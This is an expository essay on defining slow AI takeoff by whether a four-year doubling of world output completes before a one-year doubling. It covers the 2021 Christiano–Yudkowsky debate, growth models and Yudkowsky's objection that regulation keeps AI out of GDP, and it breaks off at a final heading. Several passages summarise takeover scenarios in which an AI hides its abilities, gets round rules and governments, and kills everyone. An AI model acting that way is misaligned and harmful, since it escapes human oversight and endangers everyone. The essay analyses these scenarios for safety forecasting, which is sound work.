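# Defining slow AI takeoff by economic doublings, and the objection that regulation would keep AI out of GDP

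## World output, doubling times and the 2021 debate

In AI safety, "takeoff" is the passage from AI with limited effect on the world to AI far more capable than people. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, objected that law, bureaucracy and slow adoption would keep AI from raising output much until it could bypass them. By then, he argued, it would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

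### Output and doubling time

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the value of all final goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for price changes. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting, so the steel in a new car is counted once, as part of the car. World output is the sum of every country's real gross domestic product (GDP), where "real" means adjusted for price changes. If every price and wage doubled overnight and nothing else changed, real output would stay the same. Real growth is the yearly percentage change in real output.

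Doubling time is the number of years output takes to reach twice its starting level. If output grows at a constant rate r, then after n years it has multiplied by (1 + r)^n. Setting that equal to 2 and solving gives

r = 2^(1/n) − 1, or, the other way round, n = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

At 3% a year the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. The world is close to that now. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Shorter doubling times need much higher rates:

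| Doubling time | Constant yearly growth | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 1.3 |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate is a good shortcut for estimating doubling time at 3%, but a poor one at 100%, where it gives 0.7 years instead of one. Doubling output in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. The growth need not be steady. Output also doubles if it grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years, although the first year's rate is just over half of 19%.

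In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each era: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The last figure is for a purely industrial economy, and Hanson treats the present world as a mixture of farming and industry that has not yet reached that pace. Doubling in 6.3 years requires growth of about 12% a year, so a four-year doubling would be faster than in any of Hanson's three eras. But the same estimates also make a large jump seem less implausible. The move to industry shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 144, and another jump of that size would shorten it to roughly two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern, which is sensible because it rests on two transitions and very rough guesses about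 prehistory.

### Clock time, and what "slow" means

Before Christiano's test, people mostly defined the speed of takeoff by how long it would last. Bostrom measured the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of people in nearly every field. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the AI research project AI Impacts, sets out his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

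Bostrom took the shorter times seriously because of how his book models the growth of a system's intelligence, as effort ("optimization power") divided by difficulty ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply the effort. Past a "crossover" point the system mainly improves itself, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. Brundage's (2015) review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bostrom wrote of a slow takeoff only that it "cannot be excluded". The review also records Hanson's doubt that one project could race ahead of the rest of the world, since he sees intelligence as a collection of many good mental tools with no single place to improve it.

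Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers then at Oxford, also classified takeoffs by how long they last, but with different thresholds. Their fast takeoff can last months, which Bostrom would call moderate. They also proposed a different end point, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which makes their definition partly economic.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be a moderate one in Bostrom's terms. An economy that went straight from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling would quadruple in five years. In his essay, Christiano expected the process to take only a few years, with the world changing so fast that people could easily fail to cope unless they had prepared. The match with Bostrom's category is loose, because Christiano's test sets no start or end point for machine intelligence. It depends on whether very fast growth comes before extremely fast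 growth or the world skips that stage.

The label has caused a good deal of confusion. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people take "slow" to mean a distant date when it is meant to convey "smooth". The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One commenter there showed that a smooth takeoff can still be short. Suppose that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train, that superintelligence takes 10^34, and that progress between the two comes only from using more computing power. Progress would be smooth, yet developers might cover the gap in a year. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* by noting that the face of Everest is continuous but not safe to ski down. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom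 Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

### The essay and the chats

Christiano published the essay *Takeoff Speeds* on 24 February 2018, while working at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to argue that advanced AI would by default kill everyone. Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman also took part in the 2021 discussions. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had written a long forecast of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning software that would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition sets aside the barriers to adoption that Yudkowsky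 thinks decisive. Shulman researches the economics of advanced AI, and Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* thanks him especially for introducing many of its core ideas.

The essay's case for a slow takeoff has two steps. First, a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somewhat less capable AI will come before extremely capable AI. Second, the earlier AI would already have almost as large an effect. Christiano thought this reasoning had a great record across the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

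Christiano concluded from this that a slower takeoff means larger effects, sooner. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a fast takeoff, the economy of 2039 may look much like that of 2030. If it arrives in the same year after a slow takeoff, weaker systems will already have been remaking the economy for years. The essay describes the fast alternative as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. The economy's doubling time would then fall from 23 years to about ten weeks without stopping at two and a half years.

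Another researcher, Richard Ngo, asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on it passage by passage on a chat server, and Christiano then joined in. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is part of a series of such conversations that began to appear that November. These were quick written exchanges between people who had disagreed for years, so the arguments are fragmentary and neither side offers a worked-out economic model.

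One of Yudkowsky's first complaints was about the word "sooner". People's estimates of when superintelligence will arrive depend on how they think machine intelligence improves, and those who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021, than Yudkowsky did. Both he and Christiano can be right, because Christiano compares two worlds at the same distance from superintelligence, while Yudkowsky compares two forecasts made on the same day. Which kind of takeoff would come first by the calendar is a separate question. The LessWrong post leans toward the smooth one, on the ground that useful early AI would help to build its successors.

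Yudkowsky also rejected 3,000% growth as a description of the fast view. He thought the most likely outcome was growth of about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds, so annual growth figures would never show anything unusual. Christiano was less sure of his view than Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander 2022), a summary of the debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

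Alexander sorts Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting the four-year doubling into two kinds, the first of which concerns how intelligence works. Yudkowsky argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but no space programme. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will push AI toward usefulness at every step and so should not be expected to leave a huge, easy gain unexploited. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that a small change to a brain built for chimpanzee life can open up a vast range of new abilities at once. That seems right, but it is little evidence of how likely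 an AI developer is to hit such a jump before weaker systems have spread through the economy. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to redesign itself would outpace ordinary growth curves. Christiano answered that AI mediocre at improving itself will come first.

The remaining reasons concern the world around the AI. A capable system might hide its abilities until it could act on them, and regulation might keep useful systems off the market. The objection about regulation bears most directly on output, and it does not depend on a jump in intelligence. AI could improve along a smooth curve, as Christiano expects, and regulation could still keep the gains out of output. Rejecting Yudkowsky's claims about chimpanzees therefore does not answer this objection.

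### Why it matters for safety

If AI visibly transforms the world before the most dangerous AI arrives, people get a warning. Researchers can study somewhat weaker systems and learn from failures that are not fatal, and governments have a reason to act. The drawback, as Alexander describes it, is a muddle of competing companies and states with no one in control. If the dangerous AI instead arrives in a world that looks ordinary, the safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without that practice, and a great deal depends on whoever builds the system first. People who expect a visible transformation therefore have more reason to build the capacity to steer governments and companies, while those who don't have more reason to solve the technical problem early. Yudkowsky doubted that a visible transformation would help as much as Christiano hoped, and pointed to Covid. The whole world had noticed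 the pandemic, yet the US drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries that had most of their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories.

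## What the four-year doubling test says and which growth paths pass it

### The wording

Christiano predicted that there would be "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before "the first 1 ...".

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, every growing economy that ever doubled in a year would pass, even one that went overnight from ordinary growth to explosive growth. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth. Over the four years it has multiplied by 1.03³ × 2, or about 2.2, so it has also doubled within four years. The same is true of any four years that contain a one-year doubling, provided output did not shrink during the other three. A reader of the essay noticed this in 2018. He had first taken the prediction to be true by definition,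 and then concluded that Christiano must mean two separate intervals. Christiano's shorter version, in the forum post *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), leaves out the word "complete" and is close to trivial if read literally.

In symbols, let Y(t) be output at time t, and let s be the moment when the first one-year doubling begins, so that Y(s + 1) = 2Y(s). Takeoff is slow if there is some time u, no later than s, at which

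Y(u) ≥ 2Y(u − 4).

When growth is accelerating, the latest four years always have the most growth of any four-year period, so a growth path passes the test exactly when Y(s) is at least twice Y(s − 4).

Nothing that happens after s affects the result. An economy that went from ordinary growth to five years of 19% growth and then began to double every week would pass. (Four years at 19% would not be enough, because the first one-year doubling begins almost a year before the weekly doublings do.) The test covers only the approach to explosive growth because that is what Christiano's prediction was about. He expected "merely very powerful" AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, with a gap of years rather than months or decades. The first could make output grow by perhaps 50% a year, and the second by 100%. He chose output as the measure because he thought it was a good indicator of other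 large effects of AI, including military advantages.

Christiano added that the same order should hold for other pairs of doubling times with a four-to-one ratio, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The eight-before-two test would give a result at lower growth rates (about 9% and 41% a year), and so probably earlier, but its result does not always match that of the four-before-one test.

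### A jump from 3% to 300%

The simplest path that fails the test is a sudden jump in the growth rate. Suppose output grows by 3% a year until some date and by 300% a year from then on, quadrupling each year. Output doubles in the first six months at the new rate, so the first one-year doubling begins about six months before the jump. In the four years before that doubling begins, output rises by only about 13%, not the 100% needed to pass.

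A sharp rise in growth can still pass the test if it pauses long enough at an intermediate rate. If growth goes from 3% to 30%, stays there for a little over three years and then jumps to 300%, the path passes. If the pause is at 50% instead, about two and a quarter years is enough. Christiano's guess of 50% growth followed some years later by 100% growth would therefore pass his test. A single year at 50% would not be enough, though people would surely notice it.

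### Growth that keeps accelerating

Growth can also accelerate smoothly, without a jump or a pause. A common formula for this is

Y = C / (T − t)^a,

where C is a constant, T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, and a controls the shape of the curve. No real economy can follow such a curve all the way to T, but it may follow one for a while.

Whether the curve passes depends only on a. Output doubles each time the years remaining until T shrink by a factor of k = 2^(1/a). Suppose the first one-year doubling begins with x years remaining and so ends with x − 1. Then

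x / (x − 1) = k, which gives x = k / (k − 1).

The doubling before that one began with kx years remaining and ended with x, so it lasted

kx − x = (k − 1)x = k years.

The world passes if this earlier doubling took four years or less. That means 2^(1/a) ≤ 4, or a ≥ 1/2.

With a = 1, successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and the world passes the test comfortably. With a = 1/2, they take 16, 4 and 1 years, and it only just passes. With a = 1/3, they take 64, 8 and 1 years, and it fails even though the curve is smooth.

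Along these curves the growth rate is proportional to Y^(1/a), so each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles if a = 1 and quadruples if a = 1/2. So the world passes the test as long as each doubling of output at most quadruples the growth rate. The eight-before-two version gives the same answer here, because only the ratio between one doubling time and the next matters.

Long-run history is better evidence about the overall pattern of growth than about whether growth will be smooth over one particular decade, which the test depends on. In 2020 David Roodman, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve of this family to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His projections imply that a is about 1.8, so each doubling takes roughly two thirds as long as the one before, which would pass the test comfortably. His best fit summarizes the twelve thousand years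 well but matches recent growth poorly. It has output growing by about 9% a year now, when the actual rate is about 3%, and reaching infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman found other poor matches when he added random shocks to the model. Using only data up to 1700, the model gave about a 5% chance of output as high as the actual figure for 1820. It has also predicted faster growth than the world has had since 1990.

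Growth can also accelerate without following these curves. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date. For example, the growth rate could rise by the same amount every year. Suppose the continuously compounded rate starts at 3% and rises by 25 percentage points a year. The first one-year doubling then begins about 26 months after the rate starts rising. This world still barely passes the test, because output has doubled over the preceding four years, with almost all of that growth in the last two. Few people would call it slow to go from normal growth to the start of a one-year doubling in 26 months.

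### An AI sector that grows at a constant rate

In the most awkward growth path for the test, AI grows at a constant rate, with no jump. A forum post, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, so it hardly affects the total until it is nearly as large as the other part, and soon afterwards it is most of the economy. AI progress could then be gradual in every technical sense while world output seemed to leap. The post accepts that a slow takeoff in output is possible, but says it is a little harder to draw a plausible curve in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent.

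Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is just human output plus AI output. Keep human output constant at 1, let AI output be A, and let AI output multiply by g each year. A one-year doubling begins when

1 + gA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1 / (g − 2).

If g is 2 or less, that moment never comes. If g is 3, it comes when AI output equals human output. Four years before, AI output was only A/g⁴, so the world passes if

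1 + A ≥ 2(1 + A/g⁴).

Substituting for A turns this into g + 2/g⁴ ≤ 3, which holds for g up to about 2.97. An AI sector that triples every year is therefore almost exactly at this limit, as Christiano said in his reply. Human output would presumably keep growing too, and if it grows by 3% a year, the limit on g rises to about 3.2.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Result |
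|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 500% | × 4.9 | passes |
| 2.5 | 200% | × 2.9 | passes |
| 3 | 100% | × 1.98 | just fails |
| 4 | 50% | × 1.5 | fails |
| 10 | 12.5% | × 1.1 | fails |

*(Human output constant.)*

The rows for 3 and 4 are very different from the jump from 3% to 300%. When AI output quadruples each year, it goes from 0.2% of human output to 50% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and total output rises by half. Those would be by far the fastest four years of growth in world history, and they would give people much of the warning that Christiano cares about, yet the test groups this path with takeoffs that give no warning. The row for 10 is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind, at least in the output figures.

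The two versions of the test also give different results on this path. For an eight-year doubling to finish before a two-year doubling begins, AI output can multiply by at most about 1.7 a year, or 1.9 if human output grows by 3% a year. An AI sector that multiplies by 2.5 a year would pass the four-before-one version but fail the eight-before-two version. Christiano links the two versions with "similarly", which is right for the accelerating curves above but not for this path.

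When Christiano replied to the post, he thought that the output of general-purpose AI was growing faster than threefold a year, which would mean a fast takeoff if the simple model were right and the pace held. He listed several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies. The most important is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. Each is better at some parts of a job, so they produce more together than the sum of what they would produce apart, and AI adds to output earlier. In one form of this, AI handles short tasks while people handle long ones, and he put perhaps a 30% chance on that alone making takeoff clearly slow. Work that AI is not allowed to do at all has a different effect, because it can hold total output down. Factories and computers also take time to build, and doubling research labour does not double research output. Finally, rising investment drives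 part of the present growth in AI, and investment cannot keep rising at that pace once it is very large.

The same reply also includes considerations that support the opposite conclusion. Most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. AI could then begin to speed up its own progress when its total output matched that of millions of workers, long before it matched billions. The value of adding more AI systems might also rise as they improve, which would increase g. One commenter rejected Christiano's main point outright, saying that any advantage from combining people and AI will be negligible. He said he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind about this.

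Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as the test defines it, from 30% in 2018 to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and his probability of truly abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%. These changes are consistent because the test does not measure abruptness. Near the boundary, a small change in the growth rate of AI changes the test's result but little else.

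The answer there can even depend on how output is measured. Christiano expected some reasonable measures to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how much they value AI research. A research project that will pay off enormously next year may add little to this year's sales. He thought a measure that valued everything on Earth by its expected future benefits would probably not show a fast takeoff. Such a measure seems to capture what he meant, but no statistical office calculates GDP that way. He thought the biggest open question was how much revenue general-purpose AI would earn before it transformed the economy. Revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the result depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

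### Has the world economy passed before?

AI Impacts checked whether a takeoff that failed the test would be unprecedented. It took estimates of world output from Wikipedia and calculated, for each date, how long output had taken to double. It then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long and ended before the later one began. This generalises Christiano's test from one year and four years to any n and 4n.

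They found two exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The researchers had to extrapolate for this older case. Late in the preceding period, output took about 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, so the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken some 45,000 years at that pace.

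The older exception spans the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC. The industrial revolution passes the test because, in the data AI Impacts used, growth then sped up gradually enough that every fast doubling had a suitable slower one before it. Hanson's estimate that industry shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 144 makes the change look like a jump because it compares whole eras.

These figures are weak evidence, however. AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, and the note is still there. The ancient data are a bigger problem. Most of the Wikipedia series comes from the economist J. Bradford De Long, whose *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person. The income figures rest largely on the Malthusian assumption that population growth used up most gains in production and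 left people near subsistence. The ancient part of the check therefore mostly tests guesses about how many people were alive. Roodman quotes from one widely used set of population figures, whose compilers half-jokingly admitted that they had sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky."

One disagreement among the guesses is large enough to change the result. De Long notes that most authorities give similar numbers, but one puts the population in around 5000 BC about eight times higher than the others do. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so if that authority and the usual figure for 10,000 BC are both right, output doubled at least three times in 5,000 years, and at least one of those doublings took less than 1,700 years. The doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC would then have a suitable earlier doubling and would no longer be an exception, while the break at the start of farming would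 be even sharper. The gaps between data points are also a problem. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, so we can't tell whether the rise between them was steady or sudden. When De Long reprinted his paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP* (2014), he wrote that it was time to update it.

The check shows that failing the test would not clearly break a law of history. But it is little help in estimating how likely AI is to fail the test, because it includes at most two relevant transitions, and the one that seems to have failed has the worst data.

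### Slumps, extinction and other unclear cases

As worded, the test counts recovery from a collapse as growth. Suppose a war or pandemic halves world output, and output then takes four years to return to its earlier level. That is a four-year doubling, so any later one-year doubling would count as a slow takeoff, however suddenly it came. If output recovered within a single year, that would count as the first one-year doubling, and the world would fail the test even though AI was not involved.

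AI Impacts found a mild version of this problem. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. However, output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later doubling was recovery, and the 1,200 years ending in 1200 did contain a doubling. AI Impacts concluded that this was not technically an exception and was probably a different kind of event.

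Christiano's test could easily avoid this problem by counting a doubling only if output ends at twice its highest earlier level. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, uses a similar rule, referring to the first time that world output is 25% higher than in every previous year.

The test is harder to apply if growth stays near 5% until AI kills everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, because people would then never see a four-year or a one-year doubling. Read strictly, the test gives no result in this case, because there is no first one-year doubling for a four-year doubling to precede. This is a serious gap, since one side of the debate thinks this scenario is the most likely.

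Yudkowsky suggested a way to fill this gap in his discussion with Christiano. He said he would gladly argue that no four-year doubling would come first if an AI consuming and transforming the solar system within a few days counted as the one-year doubling. On that reading, his scenario is a fast takeoff. Alexander makes the same allowance in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, saying that the output might have to be GDP as measured by AIs, after the people are gone. This keeps the spirit of the test but gives up its main practical advantage, because GDP values goods at the prices buyers pay, and nobody would be buying what a machine produced by taking Mercury apart. The reading works only because the quantities are so vast that any sensible price would give a doubling.

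The same gap affects forecasts. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) uses Christiano's wording and opened about a month after his essay. Forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance when Alexander wrote in 2022, and 57% by April 2025. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) stood at 61% in September 2025, with only 45 participants. A steadily growing AI sector would imply the opposite order, but a four-point difference in so small a group means little. More important, forecasters who want a good record can ignore the possibility that everyone dies, because nobody would be left to score the questions. The percentages are therefore best read as estimates that assume humanity survives.

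## Yudkowsky's objection: rules and slow adoption keep AI out of output

Yudkowsky made this objection in pieces over about a week in September 2021, first in his comments on Christiano's essay and then in conversations with Christiano, Cotra and Shulman. His arguments differ, and some have nothing to do with law, but they all rely on the same asymmetry. An AI that sets out to kill everyone doesn't need the permission and buyers that a new vaccine or car needs before it adds to output.

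### Permission

Yudkowsky said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years waiting for permission to sell it, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would change almost nothing. He made a similar point about AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. The program was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding those shapes, but it had hardly affected the world outside the laboratory.

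Part of the wait for a vaccine comes from testing, not bureaucracy. Trials have to run long enough to show whether the vaccine works, and careful developers would want to know that even if no regulator asked. The first Covid vaccines took most of a year even though governments were in a hurry. But this doesn't help Christiano's position much, because a delay holds down output whatever causes it.

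Driverless cars were another of Yudkowsky's examples. He told Christiano that a company about to end the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before the car went on sale. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he was serious when he said that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy one. But in 2021 he guessed that ten years would be long enough for many countries to approve driverless cars, and some cities have since let driverless taxis carry passengers.

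Other activities stay closed to AI however good the technology is. "If doubling GDP is such a big deal, go open borders and build houses," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that AI building houses would be illegal too. His point is that governments refuse free migration and free building even though both could raise output enormously without any new technology, so the prospect of AI doubling output may not persuade them to change the rules either.

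Taken literally, his claim that building houses is illegal is false, since every country builds some. Planning law mostly limits how many homes people can build where homes are worth most, and cheaper construction by robots would not change that limit. The analogy is weaker for other industries. Homeowners and many voters oppose new building and immigration, but it is less obvious who would oppose a more efficient chip factory, although workers whom AI might replace could. Christiano thought it improbable that the whole world would refuse. Yudkowsky answered that the entire developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators copy one another's mistakes more exactly than they could if they tried to coordinate.

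A ban in one industry can also block technology in another. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is nearly worthless on ordinary roads, but it would work in a new city with fences and gates, where no other cars were allowed. Yudkowsky thought people could already have built such cities with 2021 technology and gained a great deal from them. He said they hadn't, because nobody can build new cities any more.

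### Reluctance, bottlenecks and prototypes

Companies and customers can also be slow to use what the law allows, or use it badly. In the transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Yudkowsky said his gloomy view of history allowed for companies replacing already outsourced customer service with advanced chatbots, lowering its quality further. That would save the companies money without adding much to what the economy produces.

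Yudkowsky used translation to show how a technology can succeed and still hardly affect output. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AI can match people in general, but language is only one of the barriers to trade, migration and hiring across borders, and the legal barriers would remain. He would not have been shocked to see AI translation spread widely, but he would have been much more impressed if it had let more people work where they were most productive, which he thought was less than 50% likely. Shulman thought the gains would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Both could be right, because hundreds of billions would be less than 1% of world output, which is over $100 trillion.

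Bottlenecks would exist even without regulation. Yudkowsky called world output one of the smoothest measures he knew, because it adds up so many separate things. Most products also depend on many others, so the stages of production that haven't improved soon limit the gains from a huge improvement at one stage. He doubted that having ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he admitted he could be wrong. He made the same point about cheaper warehouses and a car factory without workers. This was one of his main reasons for expecting output to stay on trend until an AI could bypass the rest of the economy, for example by building its own molecular machinery.

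Finally, he expected the world-ending system to be a research prototype. Companies take time to turn prototypes into products, so the best system in a laboratory is usually well ahead of anything on sale. The prototype's developers would see obvious commercial uses for it at about the time that things started to go badly wrong. They might also keep it secret if it could design dangerous machines but could not yet do anything to make the world safe, because showing it off would attract unwelcome attention. Its abilities would then stay out of economic output without any regulator's involvement.

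### Getting round the rules

Yudkowsky's most distinctive claim is that in the economy people have already built, small amounts of cleverness are blocked and only enough to get round the rules is rewarded. His example was E-gold, an early online currency run by a company, whose operators US authorities prosecuted. A version that worked 10% better would have been just as illegal. Bitcoin has no company to prosecute, and it withstood regulators long enough to reach a market value of a trillion dollars and draw in huge amounts of electricity and computing hardware. Yudkowsky also discussed aircraft, medical technology and housing, where he thought regulation accounted for most of the cost or prevented the work altogether. He asked where there was room for a general AI revolution unless the AI was strong enough to overthrow governments.

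A week later he suggested that the economy would make little use of AI as it improved from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a slow-witted person, and then to that of a talented but very odd outsider. There might be a strange period of two years or three months when partly brilliant systems were running but nobody would let them build houses. After that, the AI would start its own economy.

He also argued that an AI capable enough to transform the world quickly despite bureaucratic resistance would already be dangerous. If so, AI able to double output and AI able to end the world would arrive at almost the same time, partly because of regulation.

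Bitcoin is a poor example for that argument. One person or a small group invented it with ordinary human intelligence, so getting around some rules takes far less ability than ending the world would. Bitcoin also added little to output, which does not include the market value of assets. Yudkowsky pointed out that the soaring values of Bitcoin and Tesla had done little for housing or steel.

The claim about small improvements is also too strong. World output grows by about 3% a year, largely through modest, legal improvements, so the economy clearly absorbs many of them. Yudkowsky only needs the weaker claim that it absorbs them too slowly for growth to reach 19%.

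### The timing as an inequality

Yudkowsky explains the timing problem in a dialogue with an imaginary opponent called Simplicio, who proposes that a useful but limited AI will appear five years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do nearly anything people can. The limited AI has a large economic effect but can't improve itself or end the world. People take one year to adopt it everywhere, and output then doubles over the next four. Yudkowsky asks what kind of AI this is supposed to be, and why nobody manages to build the more general kind during those five years.

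The same reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let W be the date when AI first becomes able to double world output in four years, once people are using it widely. Let L be the number of years that adoption takes, and let D be the date when world-ending AI appears. The doubling begins at W + L and ends four years later, so it is complete in time only if

W + L + 4 ≤ D, which gives D − W ≥ L + 4.

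In Simplicio's case L is 1, so the gap between useful AI and world-ending AI must be at least five years. Each extra year of adoption adds a year to that minimum. If AI in general took the ten years Yudkowsky allowed for driverless cars, the gap would have to be at least 14 years.

The inequality is approximate. If the end of the world counts as the first one-year doubling, as Yudkowsky suggested, that doubling begins almost a year before D, so the strict requirement is nearly L + 5. But AI will keep improving between W and D. Suppose that a year after W it can double output in two years instead of four. If adoption takes one year, the doubling would finish four years after W instead of five, and it would still count because output would have doubled over the previous four years. The requirement of L + 4 therefore applies to AI that stays about as useful as it was at W.

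Regulation affects some parts of the inequality and not others:

| Part of the objection | Effect on the inequality | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval takes years | Raises L | Regulation |
| Companies and customers adopt slowly | Raises L | Habits and incentives |
| Products lag behind prototypes | Raises L | Engineering and secrecy |
| The law forbids an activity | Makes W later | Regulation |
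| Other stages of production hold back output | Makes W later | How production works |
| Only AI that can get round the rules transforms the economy | Moves W close to D | Regulation, and how much ability it takes to get round it |
| General intelligence arrives suddenly | Moves D close to W, or before it | How intelligence works |

Rules about products don't delay D, because the dangerous AI doesn't need to be on sale. But a law that slowed the training of the most capable systems would delay D and widen the gap, making the world more likely to pass the test. Regulation can therefore push the result either way, depending on what it restricts.

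### Without a sudden arrival

The inequality also shows that slow adoption changes the result only when the gap between W and D is between four and L + 4 years, for instance between four and seven years if adoption takes three. If the gap is shorter, the world fails the test even if people adopt AI at once, and if it is longer, the world passes despite the delay.

Yudkowsky's other beliefs probably make the gap too short for the delay to matter. Cotra recalled him saying that going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours if the AI was already improving itself, or a couple of years if progress looked more like AlphaGo's. If W falls within that period, the gap is under four years in both cases, and the world fails the test with or without regulation. Christiano said he had learned from the conversation that Yudkowsky did not expect hugely profitable AI to come out of nowhere, because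 of regulation, opposition to building and general sluggishness. Yudkowsky agreed but added a separate reason, that the world-ending system would be the first to reach the core of general intelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also concludes that regulation was not the crux.

Regulation matters more to the result if AI improves gradually. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its impact grows, and notes that impact depends much more on decisions about deployment. In the inequality, W and D depend mostly on ability, while L depends on deployment.

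Davidson's model has no sudden jump, but it implies a short gap between W and D. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. If W comes at around the 20% mark and D when AI is significantly superhuman, the gap is at most about four years. A doubling that takes the full four years would then leave no time for adoption. AI that improved so quickly might well double output in two years, but even then the world would fail the definition if adoption were delayed by more than two years.

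Davidson is unsure about these figures. His median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. If it took about 10^31, he would give a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, 70% less than three years and 90% less than ten. A delay of several years would therefore make most of his fast paths fail the test, and many of them would fail without it.

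Much of the objection holds even without a sudden leap in intelligence. It requires only that AI go from useful to dangerous quickly, which Christiano also expects, and that adoption be delayed by a few years. Christiano accepted one version of this. He thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, to let it speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

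If AI improved gradually, the world would stop looking ordinary before the end, contrary to Yudkowsky's picture. Systems able to do a fifth of all jobs would exist for several years before D, and people could watch them work even if the law kept them out of most workplaces. The delay would also differ from one industry to another, and growth could begin wherever it was shortest.

### What Yudkowsky allows

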